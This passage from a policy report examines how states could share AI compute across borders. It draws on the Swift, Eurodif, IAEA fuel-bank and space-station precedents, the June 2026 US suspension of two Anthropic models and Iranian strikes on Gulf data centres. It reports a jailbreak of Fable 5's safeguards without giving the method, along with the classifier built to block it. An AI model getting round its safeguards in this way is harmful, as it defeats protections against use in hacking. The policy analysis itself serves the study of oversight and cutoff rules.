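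Other parts of the review are less convincing. The European team examined 20 searches and found no breach. If the 20 were a random sample, the team could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than 14 percent of all searches broke the rules, so the overseers' daily work is much better evidence. Europol also has a conflict of interest, because it checks American requests for data and benefits from the results. It made 52 search requests of its own in the same period, and it never had to ask the Treasury for more information before approving a request for data. The European Commission attributes this to better paperwork from the Treasury, which may be right, but Europol also had little reason to question the requests.

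The agreement had survived a more serious test in 2013. Press reports based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, alleged that the US National Security Agency was also secretly collecting Swift's data. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission questioned the Americans, found no evidence that they had breached it, and kept it in place. An agreed channel for monitoring doesn't stop a government from also collecting data secretly, and the overseers could see only the searches that went through the Treasury's system.

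In the preamble, both sides deny that the agreement sets a precedent for any other exchange of data, but its procedure would suit a compute exchange. If State A wanted detailed records about a guest from the provider in State B, it could send a request to both the provider and a joint office. The provider would release the records once the office confirmed that the request was narrow enough. Europol took two days on average to check a request. In that time, 20,000 accelerators perform about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventh of the European threshold, so such a check need not delay an investigation much. Unlike Europol, the joint office should have no use of its own for the records.

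The comparison is weaker for what the records contain. A payment message includes the payer, the recipient and the amount, which is often enough for an investigator. A provider's log shows who used the machines and for how long, but not what the model can do. Both kinds of record also stop if the user leaves. A bank that loses access to Swift sends its messages some other way, where the Treasury can't search them. A laboratory that loses access to machines in A takes its work to another host, which may not keep records.

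### Eurodif and the fuel that Iran didn't receive

Iran's experience with Eurodif is often cited as a warning to countries that invest in foreign plants. Eurodif, founded in 1973, enriched uranium in France for partners including Iran, Belgium, Italy and Spain. (Enrichment makes uranium usable in most power reactors, and further enrichment makes it usable in bombs.) Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled it to buy 10 percent of the output, and paid another $180 million for enrichment in 1977, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Only French law governed the plant, and France ran it without sharing the technology with its partners.

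Iran never received any fuel, at first by its own choice. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power and cancelled the agreement. French companies that had lost business tried to seize the loan repayments France owed Iran. *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) reports the litigation that followed. In 1984, France's highest civil court ruled that state immunity would not necessarily protect money tied to the commercial dealings in dispute.

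France's refusal came about ten years after the cancellation. By the time the two sides settled in 1991, Iran wanted nuclear power again and demanded uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. France repaid $1.6 billion, including interest, but American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so in real terms Iran got back much less than it had lent.

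Iran kept its indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif. It owned 40 percent of a holding company that owned 25 percent of Eurodif, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. But the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology. By then France was also withholding Iran's dividends, because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

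Iran has used the refusal to argue that it must enrich uranium at home. That argument leaves out the cancellation, and it would have suited a government that wanted enrichment for other reasons. Still, Iran's share in a foreign plant did not give it a claim it could enforce once relations had changed. An expert group convened by the IAEA (2005) identified part of the reason. If a shared plant rests on national law alone, the host is free to change that law. The group contrasted Eurodif with Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up by treaty. Urenco has plants in all three countries and needs their unanimous agreement to sell to outsiders.

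A state that pays for a data centre abroad in return for part of its capacity would be in much the same position as Iran. A treaty promising a stated number of machine hours would protect it better than shares in the operator. The main difference is that a country can buy several years' supply of uranium and store it at home, whereas unused machine time is lost. A guest can store only what it has already produced, such as the weights of a finished model.

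### A fuel reserve that nobody has used

Other countries besides Iran also worried about supply, and the IAEA's experts considered how to reassure buyers so that fewer would want their own enrichment plants. One option was a "virtual" bank made up of suppliers' promises. The experts pointed out that the uranium would then be in the countries those buyers trusted least.

The IAEA bought a physical reserve instead, with about $150 million from donors. It owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, where the Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. The stock was complete in December 2019. According to the IAEA's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, 90 tonnes is typically enough to fill the core of one 1,000-megawatt reactor, or to refuel it three times. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA arranged transport through Russia and, as a second route,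 China. Either country could make deliveries harder even though the IAEA owns the uranium.

A country can buy from the IAEA's uranium reserve if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supplies to a power plant and it can't get uranium on the market, from another state or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and comply with it. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved these criteria in advance. The Director General decides whether a request meets them and keeps the Board informed, so rival countries on the Board don't vote on individual requests. Countries keep the right to build their own enrichment plants.

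Nobody has yet asked for any of the uranium, according to the plant's operator in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests is hard to interpret. The bank can be useful without being used, and it may have discouraged suppliers from threatening to withhold fuel. But the market has also worked well enough that few countries needed help, and nobody knows how the Director General would handle a request from a country that powerful states wanted to punish.

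After 2022, several European countries wanted to replace Russian fuel for their Soviet-designed reactors, but the bank was of little use to them. They needed finished fuel assemblies, which manufacturers tailor to each type of reactor. The IAEA's experts had concluded in 2005 that storing a variety of assemblies was impractical, so the bank holds uranium hexafluoride, which is more flexible but still has to be made into fuel at a factory. The countries turned to other manufacturers, mainly the American company Westinghouse.

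A reserve of compute could fail in the same way if it held only hardware and the guest had lost its software, its engineers or a model that only the developer could run. It would also be more expensive to keep than uranium, which stays usable for decades, whereas accelerators become outdated in a few years. At $2 per accelerator-hour, keeping 2,000 of them idle would cost $35 million a year in lost rent. A sensible compute reserve would let others use the machines in normal times on condition that they gave them up in an emergency, though those users would probably resist.

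### Why the space station kept working

The International Space Station is the only case here where hostile states have kept sharing. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries signed its Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998, with the European countries counting as one partner. Under Article 5, each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the parts it registers and over its own nationals aboard. Article 22 lets each country prosecute its own nationals and sets out when another country may do so instead.

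The partners divide use of the station by contribution. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. On the rest of the station, the United States has 76.6 percent of shared resources such as crew time, Japan 12.8 percent, Europe 8.3 percent and Canada, which built the robotic arm, 2.3 percent. The partners try to avoid paying each other in cash. Europe, for example, supplied two connecting modules in exchange for the launch of its laboratory on an American shuttle, and covered much of its share of running costs with cargo flights.

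Two rules in Article 9 matter for a compute exchange. A partner may trade or sell its share, but an outsider may use it only if all the partners consent, much as State B would need State A's consent to rent machines to a company from State C. The partner that supplied a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. This second rule avoids arguments but gives the other partners little power to check, so the station is a poor model for inspection.

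A partner can leave the International Space Station agreement with one year's notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, suggested that sanctions could cause the station to fall from orbit. In July his successor said Russia would leave after 2024. The station's daily work continued throughout. A Russian capsule brought an American astronaut home in March. In July NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats, and by October an American had flown on a Russian rocket and a Russian on an American one. When a Russian capsule sprang a leak that December, Russia sent up an empty replacement for its crew of two Russians and an American. In April 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028.

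Mutual technical need is the obvious explanation for why the space station partnership survived. Neither half of the station was designed to fly alone. The American side supplied the gyroscopes that keep the station steady and most of its electricity, while the Russian side supplied the engines that raised its orbit and took over when the gyroscopes reached their limits. Governments also protected the arrangement. For example, the American export controls of February 2022 allowed case-by-case licences for government space cooperation.

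But need can't be the whole explanation, since other space projects with Russia ended within weeks. The satellite company OneWeb stopped using Russian rockets after Russia demanded new political guarantees, and found replacements in the United States and India, which fits the idea that partners leave when they have a substitute. ExoMars fits less well, because Europe suspended the cooperation without a replacement for the Russian rocket and landing platform its Mars rover needed. The rover was already built and due to launch in September 2022. Its launch is now planned for 2028.

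Cooperation on the station probably outlasted ExoMars because ending it would have hurt both sides sooner and more severely. Ending ExoMars left a rover in storage, while suddenly ending cooperation on the station would have endangered the crew and perhaps destroyed the only place in orbit where the United States or Russia could keep astronauts. One case can't prove this, and the partners' dependence on each other is already weakening. American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit since 2022, and NASA has hired SpaceX to build the vehicle that will bring it down.

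The sample agreement is almost the opposite of the space station, because its machines are interchangeable and each side can take its own back within weeks. Two states that wanted the station's stability would have to build a single cluster that neither could run alone, for example with one supplying the chips and the other the electricity and cooling. Either state could then stop the other's work at any time by shutting down the cluster for both. Few governments would accept that risk for computing they consider vital.

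### Lessons and exceptions

A state that fears exclusion tends to build its own system. Europe built Galileo, Russia built a payment messaging network, and Iran built enrichment plants. China was never a partner in the space station, and American law has largely barred it from working with NASA since 2011. It finished its own station in 2022. Britain is the exception, having dropped its plan for a satellite navigation system when the cost became clear. Fear of losing access will therefore push rich or determined states to build their own systems, while others stay dependent and look for better terms. In the sample agreement, State B has the stronger motive to build because half its compute is abroad, but State A has more money to do it.

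Helping to pay for a system doesn't guarantee access to it. Iran held a tenth of Eurodif and Britain had paid for part of Galileo, but both lost access to what they valued most when their relationship with the host changed. But Eurodif did supply its European partners, so part-ownership can work well between countries that stay on good terms. A guest whose relations with the host might deteriorate is the most likely to need protection, and should ask for its rights in a treaty.

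States other than the one whose law applies can often cut off access. The United States forced Swift, a Belgian cooperative, to act against the EU's wishes, and Russia and China could obstruct deliveries from the IAEA's nuclear fuel reserve. GPS is simpler because one government owns the satellites and controls the signal. Compute resembles Swift more than GPS. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, customers in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's most advanced models without warning or contractual remedy after the American directive of June 2026, and no host state had any part in that decision. Even with a perfect agreement between them, A and B could lose the use of their machines because of a decision in Washington.

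Access is safest when the side that ends it would suffer at once. The risk of immediate loss protected the space station, and it protected Sberbank's access to payment messaging for three months. It did not protect ExoMars, a mission Europe badly wanted but gave up because it could no longer accept Russia as a partner.

Finally, states will accept monitoring in return for something they want, if the monitor's powers are limited. European governments let the US Treasury search payment data because they received leads and had an overseer present. The fuel bank offers a similar bargain, uranium in return for inspection, but no country has taken it up. The Europeans could use the leads immediately, whereas the fuel bank protects against a shortage that most countries don't expect. A state that wants inspectors in another state's data centres will probably get further by offering computing time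 now than by promising help in an emergency.

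## Writing the rules for cutting off access

A cutoff right is a legal or technical power to suspend or end another party's access. Hosts and chip suppliers want such rights so that they can stop a guest that breaks the rules. Guests want limits on these rights because an offer of computing time is worth little if the host can withdraw it overnight. In June 2026 the US government used a cutoff right against two of the world's most capable AI models. It had no published rules for doing so, and most of the issues a cutoff clause must cover came up within three weeks.

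### How two models went offline for 18 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. It had also approved the release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

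Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

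Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Customers who used the new models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same moment because, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the legal duty fell on the developer rather than the platforms.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two powers Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends such "is informed" letters about particular chip buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic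 "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It is doubtful that either power covers using a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. In its opinions on cloud computing, the department had treated similar services as outside export control. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

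On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew all the controls. By the time he withdrew them, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more requests that are harmless.

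### The case for acting quickly

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. In his account, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes it in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks called the capability at stake the "operability of a cyber weapon". If that was right, waiting would have been dangerous because attackers in many countries could have used Fable 5 before anyone held a hearing. Publishing the evidence would also have shown them the jailbreak method.

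Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but an independent laboratory could have repeated the test in a few days.

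The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the order was probably a safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool. European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on a credible warning. The US government apparently wanted the models offline for everyone but had no clear power to take them from Americans, so it used export law, which applies to foreigners. The order therefore fit the danger poorly, since it covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

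The urgency could justify a short suspension while someone checked the claim, but 18 days without an independent check is harder to justify. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Britain and France

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption and failed to get one. The claim that it was refused rests on an anonymous source close to President Trump, who put the chances at "zero" in a Telegraph report relayed by The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The British government denied having asked, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The evidence that allies got no special treatment is stronger. Chatham House's *The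 US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the organisations approved on 26 June were all American. The EU had won an offer of access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

In France, politicians from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left called for less dependence on American technology. President Emmanuel Macron described the American reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle. At the G7 summit in Évian he looked for a way to give "trusted partners" access, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. His prime minister announced that France would adopt a model based on the technology of Mistral, a French developer, according to Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*

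Christakis disputes the claim, common in France, that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, pointing out that Americans lost access to the models too. The objection is convincing, and it matters when drafting an agreement, because a promise to treat allies no worse than Americans would not have helped France in June, when Anthropic cut off both.

### Watching a network or closing it

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains why a single government can have so much power over foreign users. Newcomers to a network tend to connect where many others already have, so most traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. A state with power over a hub, such as the United States over Swift, can watch the traffic (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). To do this, the state needs suitable domestic laws and institutions as well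 as a hub on its territory.

That condition helps explain the strange form of the June order. The United States had authority over Anthropic but no law written for withdrawing a dangerous model. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud services that serve them. They also point to the theory's prediction that coercion drives users to look for alternatives, as France did.

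A host that expels a guest can no longer monitor the guest's work, so it may learn more by imposing a limited suspension that leaves monitoring in place.

Two disputes over Microsoft's services in 2025 show that companies can also close a hub without an order that names the service. In February, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to disconnecting Khan, and that it had never stopped serving the court itself.

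The second customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The EU sanctioned Nayara in July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its email and other services within days. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that Microsoft had applied European sanctions to an Indian company on its own initiative. Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking with the EU about continuity of service.

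An international provider may thus obey the strictest government it deals with, even when serving a customer elsewhere. State A and State B should list in their contracts the countries whose sanctions allow the provider to suspend a guest. Providers can also promise to resist suspension orders. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Microsoft pledged in 2025 to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European services. But a lawsuit can take months, and the service would stay off in the meantime unless a judge paused the order.

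### Where access can be stopped

The speed of a cutoff, and the number of other people it affects, depend on where it happens.

| Point of cutoff | Who acts | Speed | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host order | The host's government | Hours, if the provider cooperates | One guest or the whole site |
| Licence | The chip supplier's government | At once for new chips; slower for installed ones | Deliveries, repairs and service to particular users |
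| Provider | The company that runs the machines | Minutes | One customer's account, or one job |
| Chip | Whoever holds the keys to a remote switch | Minutes, if the chip has one | Everything on that chip, whoever is using it |
| Network | The host or a telecoms company | Minutes | The guest's connection, but not necessarily its jobs |
| Model | The developer | Minutes to hours | Every user of a model that the developer serves itself |

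Cutting the network connection may not stop a training run. If State B's laboratory has already loaded its code and data, its 20,000 accelerators in State A can continue the run without any connection to B. A shutoff switch in the chips would stop it, but anyone who stole the keys to the switch could also stop a hospital's work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no such switch.

Restricting the model itself is a good way to stop a dangerous capability, because machines in many countries may be running that model. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *AI models are escaping their cages* from Rep. Lieu's office, would require the leading American developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. But an order to restrict a model affects every customer, including those who have done nothing wrong.

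Cutoffs should therefore normally happen at the provider, which can stop one job and leave the rest running. The agreement could require the host to use the narrowest method that works. That requirement would bind A and B, but not the governments and companies that control the licences, chips and models.

### Grounds and evidence

A guest wants a short, closed list of reasons for suspension. It could contain a training run above the agreed limit, use by a barred customer, refusal of an inspection, theft or hacking of the machines, and a model with a dangerous capability. Disputes over trade, elections or unrelated foreign policy would not be grounds for suspension. Late payment would justify a warning and then reduced service.

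The host will object that nobody can list every danger in advance, so the parties could add a general ground for "grave and immediate danger". A suspension on that ground would end after 72 hours unless an independent reviewer agreed to extend it. The host could then respond to a danger the rules didn't list, and the guest would know that a vague accusation couldn't keep it offline for long.

Rules for cutting off access over a dangerous capability need a way to measure the danger. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone can use it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have scored low on what it added because weaker models could do the same. The scale would be useful in an agreement if neither the developer nor one of its rivals did the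 scoring.

The guest also needs to know what the evidence is. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Anthropic had seen the factual basis for the government's concern and had a chance to fix the problem. A host can't always reveal everything, because its evidence may come from spies or contain instructions for an attack. It could give the guest a summary and show the full evidence to a reviewer with security clearance from both sides.

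Longer suspensions should require stronger evidence. A mismatch between power use and declared work might justify suspending access for three days. For a longer suspension, someone independent should have to confirm the evidence, especially when it comes from a company that competes with the guest.

### Notice and partial suspension

For an ordinary breach, such as a missing report, the guest could have 30 days to correct it. Thirty days would be much too long for an illegal training run, because a run on 20,000 accelerators that has already reached 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP needs only another week to pass 10^26.

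Rasser proposes a schedule for the United States that an exchange agreement could adapt. An emergency review would take 72 hours and lead to a temporary order, and a full written decision would follow within 30 days. If officials missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

| Time since suspension | What the host may stop | What it must have |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 72 hours | The suspected job and outgoing copies of its model | Written grounds and a credible sign of a breach |
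| 72 hours to 30 days | All large training, and other work linked to the breach | A reviewer's finding that the evidence is credible |
| After 30 days | Everything except protected uses | A full written finding that an independent expert has checked |

The guest would get no warning before the first stage. The harm would be limited, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last one after a pause. Even if the host stopped all 20,000 accelerators for 72 hours, the lost time would be worth about $2.9 million at the $2 per accelerator-hour used earlier. Interrupting service to customers is more harmful, because a bank or hospital can't wait three days for an answer. The host should therefore pause training first, which is usually both more urgent and easier to reverse.

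A partial suspension can still allow a forbidden run to finish. If the run needs another 10^24 FLOP, all 20,000 accelerators would finish it in 35 hours, but 1,000 left on could finish it in 29 days. The provider should divide the machines that stay on into small groups without fast links between them, and continue to record their use.

A hostile host could also issue one 72-hour order after another. The agreement should forbid a second emergency order on the same facts and cap unreviewed suspensions at perhaps ten days a year. B needs this cap more than A does, because A's machines provide half of B's compute.

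### Safety-critical work

The Next Web reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built around Fable 5. The parties can prevent much of this harm by registering essential uses before a dispute begins. Each guest might name up to 1,000 accelerators that would stay on for hospitals, power networks, emergency services and defence against hacking.

Guests will want to call almost everything essential, so the host needs the numerical limit and the right to inspect the register. There is little risk that a guest would use the protected machines to exceed a training limit, because 1,000 accelerators would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A guest that used them for training could also lose the protection.

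The case is harder when the hospital's model is itself the danger. The hospital could switch to an older model, as Anthropic's customers could in June, if engineers had tested the change beforehand. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend schemes that preserve access for allies' cybersecurity agencies, operators of essential infrastructure and incident responders. The approved list of 26 June worked this way, but it took two weeks to appear and included no foreign organisations. A and B could agree on their list in advance. Every organisation on it would be another possible route for misuse, so these users should accept closer logging during the emergency.

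### Retrieving data and models

A guest that loses access also needs its files back. It can retrieve some of the most valuable ones quickly. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes in a common format, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it home in less than half an hour. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days on the same connection.

Even an hour's notice would let a violator remove its model, while an honest guest with large archives needs weeks to retrieve them. The agreement could give the guest 90 days to collect everything except the weights from the disputed run. The provider would keep those weights encrypted, with the key divided between the guest and the reviewer, so that the provider couldn't copy the model and the guest couldn't remove it before the review ended.

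This protection is incomplete because laboratories often copy partly trained models to several places. B's laboratory might already have a recent version at home. The host should keep a record of large outgoing transfers, so that the reviewer at least knows what has left. If the reviewer finds a violation, the two states will still have to decide whether the guest must delete the weights, and A cannot make sure that B has deleted every copy.

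### Review and restoration

Ordinary courts are too slow to settle disputes over cutting off access. Legion sued 11 days after the June order, and the government withdrew the order a week later. A three-member panel would be faster if the two states appointed it when they signed the agreement, each choosing one member and jointly choosing the chair.

Rasser argues that a 72-hour emergency review is realistic, even though developers test their own models for months, because it checks one specific claim against tests the reviewers already have. In a compute exchange, the panel could start from the monthly records at the joint office. It would have to decide whether there were good reasons to stop the job, and could examine the model's full history later.

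If the panel misses a deadline, the suspension should lapse, because otherwise the host would benefit from delay. But the deadline should be extended for as long as the guest withholds logs that the panel has requested. A losing guest might still claim bias, and a losing host might ignore the ruling, but either would find it harder to win support from other countries.

The host should state at the outset what the guest must do to regain access. In June, according to a WIRED report cited by ASPI, American officials pressed Anthropic to fix every jailbreak, which security experts thought might be impossible. Anthropic eventually met a narrower demand by blocking the technique described in Amazon's report. An agreement should require a similarly specific fix, with a test that a third party can run. The host could restore access for registered organisations first, and for everyone else after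 the fix passes the test.

The rules for restoring access should also cover lost time. In an 18-day suspension of 20,000 accelerators, the guest would lose 8.6 million accelerator-hours, or about $17 million in rent. If the host's suspicion was reasonable but wrong, the host should return the hours within six months. If it acted in bad faith or ignored the panel, it should also pay for the guest's proven losses. Making the host pay full damages for every honest mistake would discourage it from acting in a real emergency.

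### What a guarantee can and cannot secure

Woodward and Rogoyski want dependent states to negotiate access guarantees with the governments that control frontier AI, as they already do for supplies of energy and weapons. The guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, remedies, and exceptions for allies. States could negotiate in groups and use their own strengths, such as the Dutch company ASML's lead in chipmaking machines.

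The June case is a good test of these proposals. Published criteria would have required Lutnick to say which one applied, although "military intelligence" might have been broad enough to cover the case. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, so consultation could have been little more than a telephone call. An exception for allies would have failed on the first day because Anthropic couldn't identify allied users. To work, the exception would have needed a register of approved organisations and a separate means of access for them, both set up beforehand. A right to compensation would have been the easiest to honour, since the government could have paid later.

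A state that invokes national security can break any of these promises. Many treaties explicitly allow this through an exception for essential security interests. International judges can rule that a cutoff is unlawful, but they can't force the state to restore access. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that it had the power to decide whether such an exception covered American measures against Nicaragua, and found that it didn't. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and never paid compensation. In 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its steel tariffs, but it kept the tariffs in place.

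Even if a powerful state signed a guarantee without a security exception, it would hardly be more reliable. In American courts, for example, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. Europe also concluded that it could not rely on promises of access when it built an alternative to GPS.

Guarantees can still make a cutoff slower, narrower and more expensive. The parties could allow either government to invoke national security, but only in a written notice signed by a minister, and for 30 days at a time. Protected uses and the return of data would continue during the suspension. Each side could also deposit three months' rent, about $88 million, with a bank in a third country, which would pay the guest automatically if a suspension continued without the panel's approval. Losing the deposit would not stop a government that feared a serious attack, but it might deter one that wanted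 leverage in a trade dispute.

A and B can't give each other a guarantee on behalf of the United States, which may control the licences for their chips and the developers of their models. They would have to ask the US government for its own commitment. They could seek one through the American AI exports programme, which supplies allies with packages of hardware and models. Companies selected for the programme get faster licence reviews, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such packages include enforceable guarantees of continued access.

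Any host would accept a guarantee more easily if it also improved oversight. The guest's rights to notice, review and compensation could depend on its keeping complete monthly records and admitting inspectors. The guest would then have a reason to report honestly, because a laboratory that hid a large run would lose those protections. The joint office should decide whether the records are complete, since a host with that power could use a minor fault, such as a late form, to escape its promises.

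## Preparing for war, shortage and lost access

A guest can lose its machines even if nobody decides to cut it off, because a war may destroy the data centre or the host may run short of electricity. In 2026 Iran repeatedly attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, and Amazon has permanently lost some of its customers' data there. An exchange agreement therefore needs rules for losses that neither side chose, and each guest needs somewhere else to run its most important work.

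### The attacks in the Gulf

Accounts differ about when the attacks happened. Stauffacher places them in June 2026, but news agencies and the affected companies recorded the first ones in March. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states, according to the Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). On 1 March drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Snowflake's *AWS* (2026), the incident log of a software company that runs on AWS, puts the start of the outage at 12:25 UTC, late afternoon in the UAE. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) puts the strikes before dawn, perhaps because someone mistook Amazon's Pacific times for local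 ones.

Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026) dates the first errors there to 9:56 p.m. Pacific time on 1 March, which was the morning of 2 March in Bahrain. On 23 March a second part of the Bahrain network failed, and Amazon blamed the conflict in a statement to The National (2026). On 1 April an Iranian strike started a fire at a company's site in Bahrain. According to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), the interior ministry didn't name the company, but a Financial Times source said the strike had damaged Amazon's operations.

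After a ceasefire, fighting resumed in July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time, according to Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. In August, Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, reported that satellite images showed extensive damage. Goldman counted at least five data centres that Iran and the United States had attacked by then, including one in Iran. By October, Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, had also reported attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

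The Guards' main justification was that the sites supported American military and intelligence operations. They also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region. They said the July strike was also retaliation for American attacks on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026).

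The March strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Stauffacher writes that the outages spread through neighbouring states with no role in the conflict. But in *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report from 3 March, Chan (2026) describes the disruption as local and limited. The best evidence of harm to outsiders comes from the UAE and Bahrain themselves. Both hosted American bases, but customers of their banks and delivery companies had no part in the war.

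The data losses took longer to emerge. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one fails the others can take over. This works for a fire or a power cut, but in Bahrain the attacks damaged several zones. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved, many of them using backups.

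### When a commercial data centre becomes a lawful target

The Guards' main justification matters because the law of armed conflict forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects. A commercial data centre can lose this protection if it also serves a military. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains the two-part test. The site must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that neither Iran nor the United States has ratified, but most governments regard it as customary law, which binds every state.

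Amazon shares in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and the American military AI system Maven runs on AWS, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But this doesn't show that the buildings in the UAE and Bahrain did military work, and UNIDIR knows of no public information that would settle the question. Iran's other reason for the July strike is legally weaker, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects.

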